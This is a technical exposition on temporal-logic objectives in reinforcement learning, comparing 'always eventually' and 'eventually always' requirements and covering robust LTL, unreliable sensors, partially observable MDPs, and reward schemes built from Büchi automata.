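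A vessel that always holds almost surely returns after every drift, because the probability of failing to return n times in a row is 0.1^n. It therefore satisfies GF p with probability 1. The probability of staying in position for n more steps is 0.99^n, so the vessel also almost surely drifts off again after every return, and FG p has probability 0. In the long run, it drifts off as often as it returns, so the fraction of time s that it spends in position satisfies 0.01s = 0.9(1 − s). This gives s = 0.9/0.91, or about 98.9%.

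| | Always hold | Anchor at once |
|---|---|---|
| P(GF p) | 1 | 0.8 |
| P(FG p) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Expected long-run time in position | 98.9% | 80% |
| Probability of a wreck | 0 | 0.2 |

The best policy is therefore to hold under GF p and to anchor under FG p, so the stricter formula leads to the policy with the irreversible risk. This is because of the end components. The states "in position" and "off position" form an end component with the actions "hold" and "return", but p is false in one of those states. The only end component where p is always true is "anchored", and the vessel has to risk a wreck to reach it.

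More extreme numbers make this look worse. If the drift probability were one in a billion and anchoring wrecked the vessel 99 times out of 100, an agent maximizing the probability of FG p would still anchor, because anchoring would satisfy FG p with probability 0.01 and holding with probability 0. Requiring that the vessel never be wrecked doesn't change the choice either. With w for "wrecked", FG p ∧ G ¬w has probability 0.8 under anchoring and 0 under holding.

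The preference reverses if the drift probability is exactly zero, since holding then satisfies FG p with probability 1. Littman and colleagues found that the preferred action for "always p" can change just as abruptly. In their example, an agent chooses between two actions, each of which keeps it in a good state with some probability per step. If that probability is exactly 1 for one action and just below 1 for the other, only the first is near optimal. If both are just below 1, the agent may as well choose either. The probability of satisfying GF p also jumps in the vessel example, because holding satisfies it with probability 1 for any positive chance of return and with probability 0 if return is impossible. These jumps make FG p and GF p hard to evaluate when the transition probabilities are unknown.

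FG p would be a reasonable choice for a job that any later movement would ruin, such as supporting a permanent structure. In ordinary station-keeping, a vessel that drifts off for about one step in every hundred still does most of its work, but it earns no credit for this under FG p.

The conflict depends on the wreck being permanent. If a salvage crew could always refloat the vessel and return it to its position, the vessel could try the anchor repeatedly until it held. FG p and GF p would then both have a maximum probability of 1.

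### Probability thresholds

Designers often specify a minimum probability instead of asking for the maximum. With the same p and threshold, FG p is still at least as strict as GF p. For example, any policy that satisfies FG p with probability at least 0.9 also satisfies GF p with probability at least 0.9.

With different thresholds, the implication can fail in both directions. For example, holding meets "GF p with probability at least 0.99" but not "FG p with probability at least 0.5", while anchoring meets the second requirement but not the first, so neither requirement is stricter. Replacing GF p with FG p and lowering the threshold to compensate therefore changes the task.

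No policy for the vessel meets both requirements. Let x be the probability that a policy ever drops the anchor. If the vessel never anchors, it satisfies GF p almost surely but almost surely violates FG p. If it does anchor, it satisfies both formulas with probability 0.8. So for every policy, including those with memory:

P(GF p) = 1 − 0.2x

P(FG p) = 0.8x

As x increases, the probability of FG p rises by four percentage points for each point that the probability of GF p falls. Reaching 0.5 on FG p requires x = 0.625, which limits GF p to 0.875. Keeping GF p at 0.99 limits x to 0.05 and FG p to 0.04.

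Intermediate thresholds also affect what kind of policy the agent needs. Suppose the designer requires GF p with probability at least 0.9 and, subject to that, wants to maximize the probability of FG p. The best value of x is 0.5, which gives FG p a probability of 0.4. A policy that depends only on the current state can't achieve this, because x is 0 if it never drops the anchor and 1 if it drops it with any positive probability each time the vessel is in position, since it will then almost surely do so eventually. The agent can achieve it by tossing a fair coin once, before the run, to decide whether to anchor immediately or hold forever.

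Wagner and colleagues give an example with the same structure and prove a general result about maximising the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, subject to a minimum probability of visiting another set infinitely often. If the constraint can be met, some optimal policy chooses at random between two deterministic policies at the start and follows the chosen one throughout. Like the corridor robot's policies, these two need only one bit of memory beyond the current state.

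Such a policy meets the threshold as an average over runs. If there is only one vessel, the coin toss gives it a 50% chance of taking the full 20% risk of a wreck and a 50% chance of taking none. Averaging makes more sense for a large fleet of cheap vessels than for one vessel with a crew, so the policy's acceptability depends on what the threshold was for.

### Different conditions

The order between FG and GF also applies only when both concern the same condition. If the robot stays parked at the charger, it satisfies FG c but not GF i, whereas if it keeps shuttling, it satisfies GF i but not FG c.

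An FG requirement need not be stricter than a GF requirement if the two use different thresholds for the same quantity. Let "near" mean within 50 metres of the mark and "close" mean within 1 metre. A vessel on a long chain that settles 30 metres away satisfies FG near but not GF close. One that roams over several kilometres but keeps crossing the mark satisfies GF close but not FG near, so neither requirement implies the other. FG p does imply GF q if every state that satisfies p also satisfies q, so FG close implies GF near.

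A designer can sometimes use this to avoid the vessel's dilemma. If the engines can always keep the vessel within 50 metres, and the 1% drifts only take it out of the 1-metre zone, then holding satisfies FG near with probability 1 and the vessel doesn't need the anchor.

### Robust LTL: grading the failures

Ordinary LTL gives every violation the same value, "false". Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, introduced a logic that distinguishes mild violations from severe ones. They use the same formulas as LTL but give them five truth values. For "always p", each value is a row of four digits, which record whether G p, FG p, GF p and F p hold:

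| Value | Behaviour of p on the trace |
|---|---|
| 1111 | p never fails |
| 0111 | p fails, but only finitely often |
| 0011 | p is true infinitely often and false infinitely often |
| 0001 | p is true at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | p is never true |

These are the four standard formulas from Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy. *Being correct is not enough* (2021), a later paper on robust LTL, uses that hierarchy again to motivate the values.

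Tabuada and Neider also explain why there are only five cases. They consider formulas whose truth depends only on how many times p is true and how many times it is false, regardless of order. In a trace with three failures, one can then move the failures next to each other without changing the formula's value. The value of a formula built from G and F alone doesn't depend on how long a repeated state lasts, so three failures in a row have the same effect as one. The five cases therefore differ only in whether p fails never, finitely often or infinitely often, and likewise in how often it is true.

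They were mainly motivated by specifications that include an assumption. A designer might write G a → G p, where a means "the wind is within the design limit". In ordinary LTL, a single gust above the limit makes this true whatever the vessel does afterwards. In robust LTL, the implication is fully true only if G p has at least as high a value as G a. If the wind exceeds the limit only finitely often, the vessel may lose its position for a while but must eventually keep it for good. If the wind keeps exceeding the limit but also keeps dropping back within it, the vessel must return to position infinitely often. If G p has a lower value than G a, the implication takes the value of G p, which shows how much of the guarantee still holds.

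The response formula G (r → F i) from the inspection task also has grades. If it isn't fully true, the next value down requires GF r → GF i, the weaker version of the response form. Below that is FG r → GF i, which requires infinitely many visits to the site only if, from some point on, a request arrives at every step. Tabuada and Neider note that computer scientists already knew these two conditions as strong and weak fairness, and they count this in favour of their choice of grades.

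Robust LTL takes more computation than ordinary LTL. The number of automaton states can grow as 5^n, where n is the number of subformulas, compared with 2^n for ordinary LTL. For ten subformulas, that is about 9.8 million states instead of 1,024. But robust LTL doesn't require the designer to supply penalties or error measures, as several earlier approaches to robustness did.

Because the grades leave out numbers, they don't reflect how often a vessel is in position. A vessel in position 98.9% of the time gets 0011, and so does one that returns on the doubling schedule. A vessel that stays in position for a million years and then sinks gets only 0001.

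Each grade also describes a single trace, so comparing policies requires combining grades with probabilities. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (Zimmermann, 2023) does this with thresholds. Each of the four formulas gets a 1 if its probability reaches a chosen threshold and a 0 otherwise. Zimmermann proves that evaluating such a specification on a finite Markov chain still takes polynomial time.

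His method ranks the vessel's policies differently depending on the threshold. Holding satisfies G p and FG p with probability 0 and GF p and F p with probability 1, so its grade is 0011 at any positive threshold. Anchoring immediately satisfies G p, FG p and GF p with probability 0.8, and F p with probability 1 because the vessel starts in position. Its grade is 1111 at a threshold of 0.75, which is better than holding, but 0001 at 0.9, which is worse. The ranking reverses at 0.8, so the designer has to decide how much risk of a wreck to accept before using the grades to choose a policy.

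Robust LTL doesn't seem to have caught on in reinforcement learning. Researchers have mainly used it to verify systems, monitor them as they run and construct controllers. *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (2022) comes closest to a learning agent. It covers games with robust LTL specifications and strategies that adapt to the environment at runtime. A learning algorithm could try to maximise the probabilities of G p, FG p, GF p and F p in strict order of priority, and Wagner and colleagues cite work by Hahn and colleagues (2023) on learning with priorities of this kind. In the vessel example, though, the agent would choose anchoring over holding because anchoring gives G p a probability of 0.8 and holding gives it 0, and it would never compare the two policies on GF p.

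## What changes when the agent cannot be sure the condition held?

A robot uses a sensor, such as a contact switch or a camera, to detect that it has reached its charger, and sensors make mistakes. GF c is about the charger, but a learning algorithm that sees only the sensor's output is working with a formula about the sensor. For a condition p, let d mean "the sensor reports p". The true trace shows when p holds, and the record shows when d holds. They disagree when the sensor reports p while p is false (a false positive) or misses p when it is true (a false negative).

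Suppose that at each step, regardless of what happened earlier, the sensor gives a false positive with a fixed nonzero probability if p is false, and a false negative with another fixed nonzero probability if p is true. If p never holds, the false-positive probabilities add up to infinity, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma the record almost surely contains infinitely many false positives and satisfies GF d. If p always holds, then by the same argument the record almost surely contains infinitely many false negatives and violates FG d.

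The opposite errors do no harm. A sensor that sometimes misses p but never invents it will almost surely detect p infinitely often if p is true infinitely often, and only finitely often otherwise. GF d then has the same truth value as GF p. Likewise, a sensor that only gives false positives leaves FG intact, because it still correctly reports infinitely many of any infinite set of failures. Almost surely, then:

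| Errors the sensor makes | GF d | FG d |
|---|---|---|
| False positives only | true | same as FG p |
| False negatives only | same as GF p | false |
| Both | true | false |

If the sensor makes both kinds of error, even once in a billion steps, every policy satisfies GF d with probability 1 and FG d with probability 0. An agent that maximises the probability of GF d therefore has no reason to visit the charger.

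### What a detection is worth

The frequency of detections is more informative. If p is true for a fraction f of the time, the sensor reports it for a fraction (1 − b)f + a(1 − f) of the time, where a is the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.05, a robot that shuttles along the 12-move corridor is at its charger for one step in 24, and its sensor reports the charger at about 4.9% of steps. For a robot that never charges, the frequency is 1%. A designer who knows a and b can therefore calculate f from the detection frequency. But the frequency is also 1% for the doubling schedule, which satisfies GF c with ever-growing gaps, so it doesn't always show whether GF c holds.

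A single detection of p may be unreliable when p is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office with 108 grid cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is present. When it reports a machine, the probability that one is there is only about 65%, because the other 106 cells can each produce a false positive.

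In a recurring task, the probability that a detection is genuine also depends on the policy. By step 1,048,576, a robot on the doubling schedule has visited its charger 21 times. A sensor with a false-positive rate of 0.01 has produced about 10,500 false detections by then, so only about 0.2% of its detections are genuine.

### Several detections in a row

An obvious remedy is to count a visit only after k consecutive detections. Suppose p is false throughout and the false-positive rate is 0.01. Let E(m) be the expected number of steps until the sensor has given m false positives in a row. The equation for runs of failures under bounded recurrence applies again, now with probability 0.99 that the count goes back to zero:

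E(m) = E(m − 1) + 1 + 0.99 E(m)

This simplifies to E(m) = 100 (E(m − 1) + 1), which gives 100, then 10,100, then 1,010,100. With k = 3, a spurious confirmation takes 1,010,100 steps on average, about ten thousand times longer than the wait for a single false positive. But for any fixed k, spurious confirmations still almost surely happen infinitely often. At k = 5 the average wait is about 10 billion steps, which may be long enough for a real mission but doesn't change the truth value of GF in the record.

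The rule also changes the task, because a robot that touches the charger for only one step at a time will rarely have a visit confirmed. For FG, the corresponding rule records a failure only after k consecutive misses. With a false-negative rate of 0.01 and k = 3, false alarms are just as rare, and they also continue indefinitely.

Increasing k over time does work. Suppose the monitor numbers the steps from 1 and requires as many consecutive detections as the step number has digits: one up to step 9, two up to step 99, seven at step one million. For a robot that never charges, the expected number of spurious confirmations is at most 0.09 in the first nine steps, 0.009 in the next ninety, and so on. The total over the infinite run is at most 0.1, so almost surely there are only finitely many. A robot that keeps returning must make its stops slightly longer as time passes, but it can still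 get infinitely many genuine confirmations. The monitor needs unlimited memory, because it has to count steps forever.

### Errors that persist

These results assume that errors occur independently at each step, but real faults often persist. If the contact switch jams before a run and always reports "not at the charger", GF d is false however often the robot charges, so GF no longer tolerates false negatives. If the switch jams so that it always reports "at the charger", FG d is true even for a robot that never charges, so FG no longer tolerates false positives.

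Detection errors can also depend on location. If a camera always mistakes a shiny panel for the charger, a robot parked at the panel satisfies both GF d and FG d. Requiring more detections in a row doesn't help, because every reading at the panel is wrong in the same way. If the panel is easier to reach than the charger, an agent that learns from the recorded detections may well learn to stay at the panel. A second sensor that works on a different principle would help more than a second reading from the camera.

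Bursts of errors make the k-in-a-row rule less effective, but not useless. Suppose a fault starts with probability 0.0001 per step and makes the sensor report p for the next 100 steps. The overall false-positive rate is still about 1%, but the first run of three false positives now appears after about 10,000 steps on average, instead of 1,010,100 with independent errors.

At the other extreme, a sensor that errs only while it warms up does not change whether GF or FG holds, even if every reading is wrong for the first thousand steps, because neither formula depends on any finite number of readings.

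### Places that have a property only sometimes

A detection can also be uncertain because the world varies, as when a charger is free at some moments and occupied at others. A probabilistically labelled MDP models this by giving each state a probability for each set of propositions that might hold there. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses these label probabilities for uncertainty about the environment and transition probabilities for uncertainty about the robot's motion. The agent knows neither set in advance, but it always observes its current state and the propositions that hold there.

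Suppose a robot with an error-free user detector waits in a room that a user enters with probability 0.01 at each step. The robot almost surely meets the user infinitely often, so "always eventually meet the user" is satisfied. Now suppose the room is always empty and the detector has a false-positive rate of 0.01. The detector's record has the same probability distribution as before, yet the robot never meets anyone. No amount of data from the detector can distinguish the two cases, so the designer has to know whether the 1% comes from real visits or false positives.

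A probabilistically labelled MDP becomes an ordinary MDP once the current label is part of the state, so the results about end components apply. The transition probability is the probability of the move multiplied by the probability of the new label, so the model draws the label afresh at every step. This is wrong for a fact that is unknown but fixed. Suppose the charger is equally likely to be in either of two rooms and never moves. If the model gives each room a label probability of 0.5, a robot that waits in one room almost surely finds the charger there infinitely often. In reality, the robot has a 0.5 probability of ever finding the charger there. The state has to include the charger's true location, which the robot cannot see.

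An early experiment with this kind of model comes from Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*. Their simulated robot moved on a 10 × 10 grid where two targets, a user and the obstacles appeared in certain cells with unknown probabilities. At each step it could move in one of four directions or stay, and could take a picture or not, which made ten actions. It had to:

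- visit target 1 at least once;
- photograph target 2 infinitely often;
- visit the user infinitely often, but not before the first visit to target 2;
- never hit an obstacle.

The team trained the robot with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. When the robot always moved as intended, training took 260,000 episodes and about half an hour, and the resulting policy satisfied the specification with probability 1. In a second version, the robot carried out its chosen action with probability 0.8 and otherwise took a different action at random, and the satisfaction probability was 0. The labels were equally uncertain in both versions, so the difference came from the motion. Every trip between the user and target 2 now carried some risk of hitting an obstacle, as in the corridor with a ramp beside the pit.

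### Learning from labels that may be wrong

According to *PlatoLTL* (2026), which trains agents on many LTL tasks at once, most work on learning from LTL still assumes that the agent knows the true labels. Recent experiments on misread labels mainly use tasks that end. Parac's team, for example, trained agents on errands such as fetching coffee and taking it to an office within 500 steps. A reward machine, a finite automaton that assigns rewards as the agent makes progress, defined each errand. Because the labels were unreliable, the agent kept a probability for each state of this machine, updated the probabilities after every reading and used them to choose its actions. It also had to learn the reward machine.

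On the coffee errand, the agent eventually performed as well as one with a correct, handwritten machine, even when only 80% of the sensor's detections were right. A method that assumed perfect labels did well without noise but much worse with it. On tasks that required visiting places in order, agents at the 80% level did well with up to three places, less well with four, and mostly failed with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of a successful run with no misreadings falls exponentially with the length of the task.

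They also tested a simpler rule that treats a proposition as true whenever its probability exceeds a threshold. At the 80% level, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection, so the agent learned nothing.

False positives can accumulate even in a short task. When every sensor on the coffee errand was unreliable, the agent with the handwritten machine did worse than the agent that learned its own. At each step, false readings could slightly raise the estimated probability that the errand was finished, and over an episode this could end the run too early. With the learned machine, this probability happened to grow more slowly. On an infinite run, any constant rate of such errors would eventually produce a false "finished", just as it makes GF d true.

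### Acting without seeing the whole state

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) treats unreliable labels as partial observation. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) groups states that look the same to the agent. A policy may use the sequence of groups seen so far and the agent's past actions, but not the state itself. An unreliable sensor fits this model if the latest reading is part of the state. The specification still refers to the true p, so the problem with GF d and FG d does not arise, provided the designer has a correct model of the sensor.

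An agent can satisfy GF p without ever knowing when p holds. Suppose the corridor robot on the wet floor has no sensors. It alternates between driving 12 moves towards the charger and 12 towards the site, and a wall stops it at each end. Each move succeeds with probability 0.95, so wherever the robot starts a sweep, it reaches the end with probability at least 0.95^12, or about 54%. It therefore almost surely visits both ends infinitely often.

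Whether such a policy exists is much harder to determine in general. Baier, Bertrand and Größer (2009), in *Probabilistic Automata over Infinite Words*, summarise their results on four versions of the question, and Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, list the same answers and add the case where the required probability lies strictly between 0 and 1:

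| Is there a policy that satisfies the formula … | GF p | FG p |
|---|---|---|
| almost surely? | decidable | undecidable |
| with positive probability? | undecidable | decidable |
| with at least a given probability between 0 and 1? | undecidable | undecidable |

"Undecidable" means no algorithm gives the right answer for every POMDP. The two decidable questions take exponential time in the worst case. If the agent can observe the full state, the corresponding questions can all be answered in polynomial time.

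The two decidable questions depend only on which states the agent might be in, and not on how likely each one is. For almost-sure GF p, the argument goes as follows:

1. The agent keeps track of the set of states it might be in. With n states, there are at most 2^n such sets.
2. It chooses at random among the actions that keep almost-sure success possible from every state in the set.
3. From every such state, some sequence of these actions leads to p. There are only finitely many combinations of state and set, so the chance of reaching p within some fixed number of steps never falls below a positive minimum.
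4. The agent gets this chance again and again, so it almost surely reaches p infinitely often.

To decide whether some policy can satisfy FG p with positive probability, the algorithm looks for a state from which an agent that knew it was there could keep p true forever. If the real agent has any chance of reaching such a state, it can at some point act as if it had arrived, and with positive probability it will be right. Chatterjee and colleagues recall a proof that if no such state is reachable, FG p has probability 0 under every policy.

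### When small risks add up

The answers to the other two questions can depend on how fast a risk shrinks. An automaton from Baier and colleagues shows this, and it can be recast as a robot with a charging plug. Each attempt to latch the plug succeeds with probability 0.5, and further attempts do no harm, but the robot can't see whether the plug has latched. Switching on the current charges the robot and loosens the plug again if the plug is latched, but burns the robot out permanently if it isn't.

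If the robot always makes 10 attempts before switching on, it burns out with probability 1/1,024 in each round. It survives 1,000 rounds with probability about 38%, and eventually burns out with probability 1. If it instead adds one attempt per round, making 10, then 11, then 12, its burnout risks over all rounds add up to less than 0.002. It therefore keeps charging forever with probability about 0.998, though the gaps between charges grow without limit.

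Whether a schedule like this works depends on the exact probabilities. Suppose the robot makes 1.5 × log₂(i + 1) attempts, rounded up, in round i. It has a positive chance of charging forever if each attempt fails with probability 0.5, but it almost surely burns out if each fails with probability 0.7. In a fully observed finite MDP with a memoryless policy, whether GF p has positive probability depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

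The plug example only suggests that the problem is hard. Baier and colleagues prove it undecidable by showing that an algorithm for deciding whether GF p can hold with positive probability would also solve a problem about finite probabilistic automata that no algorithm can solve.

The result for almost-sure FG p follows by negation. An agent that observes nothing can only follow a fixed sequence of actions (or choose one at random), and a sequence satisfies FG p almost surely exactly when it gives GF ¬p probability 0. Whether any sequence does so is also undecidable. *Alternating Tree Automata with Qualitative Semantics* (2020) relies on this result and sketches the same proof.

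Persistence can involve the same balance of risks. Suppose switching on too early only trips a fuse, which the robot can reset before continuing. The robot must charge infinitely often and trip the fuse only finitely often. If it makes a fixed number of attempts per round, it keeps tripping the fuse forever. If it makes one attempt in the first round, two in the second and so on, the expected number of trips is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, so it almost surely meets both requirements.

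The undecidable questions would remain undecidable even with a perfect sensor for p. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the negative results hold even if the agent's observations always determine whether the formula is satisfied. The difficulty comes from the rest of the state, such as the latch.

### Policies with finite memory

Any controller an engineer can build has finite memory, so Chatterjee and colleagues ask whether a finite-memory policy exists. Under this restriction, all four questions about almost-sure and positive probability are decidable in exponential time. Whether a policy can meet a probability threshold strictly between 0 and 1 remains undecidable.

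The agent may need to remember more than the set of states it might be in. In one example, an agent has two actions, a and b, and six states that all look alike. Four are good and form two pairs, and the agent stays within a pair if it alternates a and b in the right order. Otherwise it passes through one of the two bad states, which sends it into a pair at random. The set of possible states is always all six, so a policy based only on this set must treat every step the same way. Whether it always chooses a, always chooses b or chooses between them at random, it almost surely visits bad states infinitely often. Alternating a and b needs one bit of memory and almost surely brings the agent into a pair it never leaves, which satisfies FG "good".

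The general bound on memory is much larger for FG p than for GF p. If any finite-memory policy satisfies FG p almost surely in a POMDP with n states, then one with at most 2^(6n) memory states does too. For ten states, this bound is about 10^18, compared with at most 1,024 sets for almost-sure GF p.

Restricting memory can also change the answer. Under any finite-memory policy, the robot with the dangerous plug has probability 0 of charging forever, because its risk per round can't keep shrinking. That isn't necessarily a reason to reject the robot. Suppose it makes up to 10 attempts in the first round and raises that limit by one each round until it reaches 64. This policy needs only finite memory. The robot will almost surely burn out eventually, but the probability that it does so within the first billion rounds is about 0.2%.

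## How is the requirement turned into a reward?

A learning algorithm can't wait to find out whether a run satisfies GF c, because no finite part of the run settles the question. It needs a number at every step. Most methods produce one in four stages:

1. A translation program turns the formula into a Büchi automaton.
2. The algorithm runs the automaton in step with the MDP, which gives the product MDP.
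3. The agent receives a reward whenever the automaton takes an accepting transition.
4. An ordinary learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, looks for the policy with the highest total reward.

The first two stages preserve the satisfaction probability if the automaton is suitable. The reward is harder to get right, because the policy that maximizes it may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

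### From formula to automaton

The automaton for GF p has one state and two transitions that loop back to it. The automaton takes one loop when p is true and the other when p is false, and only the first is accepting. A run therefore takes the accepting loop infinitely often exactly when p is true infinitely often.

The inspection robot needs an automaton with two states, "charger next" and "site next", for GF c ∧ GF i. The automaton stays in "charger next" until c holds, then moves to "site next". It stays there until i holds, then returns to "charger next". This return transition is accepting, so each accepting transition marks one completed round. The two states also give the robot the one bit of memory it needs in the middle of the corridor.

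No deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes FG p, for the same reason that FG p isn't a recurrence property. If one did, it would accept a trace in which p fails once after each accepting transition and otherwise holds, even though p fails infinitely often in that trace.

A nondeterministic automaton avoids this by guessing when p has failed for the last time. The automaton for FG p starts in a waiting state and may jump at any moment to a second state. It stays there as long as p is true, and every step there counts as accepting. If p fails after the jump, the automaton enters a dead end. A trace satisfies FG p exactly when some choice of jump leads to acceptance, since any jump after the last failure works.

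*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) defines a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton as one with two parts. Nondeterministic choices occur only in the initial part. The other part contains all the accepting states, and in it the next label fully determines the next state. Every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton of this kind.

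During learning, the agent makes the guess. The jump is an extra action that changes the automaton's state but not the environment. Voloshin and colleagues describe it as the agent's belief that it has completed the "eventually" part of the task. The agent can't undo the jump. The vessel from the earlier example can safely jump once its anchor holds. If it only holds position with its engines, it has no good moment to jump, because each time it drifts off after about 100 steps on average.

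Some nondeterministic automata are unsuitable because guessing correctly would require knowledge of the future. For example, an automaton might begin by guessing the result of a coin toss and accept every continuation if the guess is right. Every trace has an accepting run, but an agent that has to guess before the toss succeeds only half the time. Kazemi and colleagues call an automaton "good for MDPs" if, in every MDP, the highest probability of acceptance in the product equals the highest probability of satisfying the specification. The automaton for FG p meets this definition because the agent can wait until it has reached an end component where p is always true and then jump.

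### The product

Each state of the product MDP pairs a state of the environment with a state of the automaton. An ordinary action changes both, while a jump changes only the automaton's state. A 13-cell corridor and the two-state automaton give 26 pairs. A policy that depends only on the current pair is memoryless in the product MDP, but in the original corridor it acts as a policy with one bit of memory.

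In the product, every LTL formula, including FG p, becomes a recurrence condition, which requires taking accepting transitions infinitely often. One reward scheme can therefore serve for all of them. From here on, "visit" means an accepting transition.

The algorithm doesn't have to build the product in advance. It can store the automaton's current state and update it from the labels as the agent moves. This matters for larger problems, such as Kazemi and colleagues' largest benchmark, where 2,592 environment states become 15,426 product states.

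### One point per visit

The obvious reward, one point per visit to a state where p holds, can favor an action that is less likely to satisfy GF p. Suppose action A leads with certainty to a visit every 10 steps, while action B leads with probability 0.5 to a visit at every step and otherwise to a trap with no visits. A satisfies GF p with probability 1 and B with probability 0.5, but B has the higher expected reward, averaging 0.5 points per step compared with 0.1 for A.

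With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected returns are:

A: 0.9^10 + 0.9^20 + … = 0.9^10 / (1 − 0.9^10) ≈ 0.54

B: 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.5 × 9 = 4.5

The agent chooses B. If p means "at the charger", this choice gives it a 50% chance of charging frequently and a 50% chance of never charging.

Raising the discount factor doesn't help. For a discount factor γ, B's return divided by A's is

0.5 × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^9)

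and this is at least 5 for every γ below 1. B also wins without discounting, since the average reward per step is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. Voloshin and colleagues give a similar example in which the safe action leads to a visit every second step. The agent prefers the gamble whenever it succeeds more than half the time, whatever the discount factor. In both examples, the reward depends on how often visits happen, whereas GF p depends only on whether they keep happening.

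### Discounting at visits instead of at every step

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) ends the run at random. After each visit, the run continues with probability ζ, a number slightly below 1. Otherwise it stops and the agent receives its only reward, which is 1. A run that would make n visits earns the reward with probability 1 − ζ^n, and one that would make infinitely many earns it almost surely. The expected reward is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, the same as their satisfaction probabilities, so the ten-step gaps no longer count against A.

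Eventual discounting, from Voloshin and colleagues, gives one point per visit but applies the discount factor γ only at visits. Time between visits costs nothing. A run with n visits earns

1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1) = (1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ)

and a run with infinitely many earns 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the expected returns are 10 for A and 5 for B. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns them into 1 and 0.5. With γ = ζ, this rescaled return equals the chance of earning the reward under random termination, for every n, so the two schemes always rank policies in the same order.

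Neither scheme discounts the steps between visits, which causes a practical difficulty. Many convergence results for Q-learning rely on a discount factor below 1. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications Using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use two discount factors: γ_B at visits, and γ, which is much closer to 1, at all other steps. Each visit earns 1 − γ_B. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, let v be A's value at the moment of a visit. The next visit is ten steps away, nine of which are ordinary, so

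v = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9999^9 × v

which gives v ≈ 0.918. The agent makes its choice ten steps before the first visit, so A is worth 0.9999^10 × v ≈ 0.917. B is worth 0.5 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.500.

According to Kazemi and colleagues, random termination can also be combined with ordinary discounting if the discount factor is large enough. With ζ = 0.99 and a discount factor of 0.9999, A is worth 0.909 and B 0.495. Lowering the discount factor to 0.99 reverses the order again, with A worth 0.086 and B 0.249.

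| Reward scheme | A | B | When it finds the best policy in a finite MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per visit, discount 0.9 | 0.54 | 4.5 | no general guarantee |
| One point per visit, average reward | 0.1 | 0.5 | if every product state is reachable from every other |
| Random termination, ζ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.5 | if ζ is close enough to 1 |
| Two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.9999 | 0.917 | 0.500 | if both are close enough to 1, and γ much closer than γ_B |
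| Eventual discounting, rescaled | 1 | 0.5 | if γ is close enough to 1 |

### How close is close enough?

The repairs give too much reward to runs that make many visits and then stop. Suppose a third action, C, leads to exactly 100 visits and then to none, so it satisfies GF p with probability 0. Under eventual discounting with γ = 0.99, its rescaled return is 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.634, which ranks C above B. With γ = 0.999, C's return falls to about 0.095.

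Voloshin and colleagues prove a bound on this error. For a given policy, let O be the expected number of visits on runs that violate the formula. The policy's rescaled return differs from its satisfaction probability by at most O × ln(1/γ). For C, O is 100, so the bound at γ = 0.999 is about 0.100, close to the actual error of 0.095. If m is the largest value of O for any policy, the satisfaction probability of the policy with the highest return is at most 2m × ln(1/γ) below the best satisfaction probability.

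In a finite MDP, m is finite because only finitely many deterministic policies on the product need to be considered. Some value of γ below 1 therefore always works, but the designer can't calculate it without knowing something about the transition probabilities. If the robot has to cross a ramp on every round trip and falls off with probability 0.02, it completes 49 rounds on average before it falls. If the probability is one in a million, it completes about a million. At γ = 0.9999, the robot's rescaled return in the second case is 0.990, although it satisfies the formula with probability 0. Its policy would beat one that satisfies the formula with probability 0.98. Voloshin and colleagues remark that such policies can look optimal for an extremely long time.

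Long gaps cause errors with two discount factors as well. Bozkurt and colleagues let both factors approach 1 so that the ratio r = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0. In the two-action example, A's value is roughly 1/(1 + 9r), where 9 is the number of ordinary steps between visits. The constants above give r = 0.01. If both factors were 0.9999, r would be 1 and A's value would be only about 0.1, so keeping the factors equal as they approach 1 does not help. Even with r = 0.01, if A's visits are 200 steps apart, its value falls to 0.332 and it loses to the other action.

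Shao and Kwiatkowska criticise earlier methods for proofs that normally show only that suitable constants exist, or give bounds so strict that learning becomes inefficient. They offer tighter bounds and a product with a counter of the visits so far, up to a fixed maximum. They also evaluate learned policies with the model checker PRISM, which calculates the satisfaction probability directly. Researchers can do this in a benchmark because they know the transition probabilities, even though the agent doesn't.

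For FG p, a fixed discount factor introduces a tolerance for failure that is not in the formula. After the jump, every step where p is true counts as a visit. Suppose a vessel that holds position with its engines has a 1% chance of drifting off at each step. Its rescaled return is (1 − γ)/(1 − 0.99γ), which is about 0.01 at γ = 0.9999. Anchoring has a return of about 0.8, so the agent correctly anchors. If the drift probability is instead one in a billion, holding position has a return of 0.99999 and the agent holds. This is the wrong choice for FG p, because holding position still satisfies the formula with probability 0, but most operators would prefer it to a 20% chance of a wreck. At this γ, the agent switches from anchoring to holding when the drift probability falls below about one in 40,000.

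### Average reward in a single run

These schemes normally assume that the agent learns in episodes, with the environment returning to its starting state every so often. Kazemi and colleagues want the agent to learn in one uninterrupted run, so they use the average reward per step.

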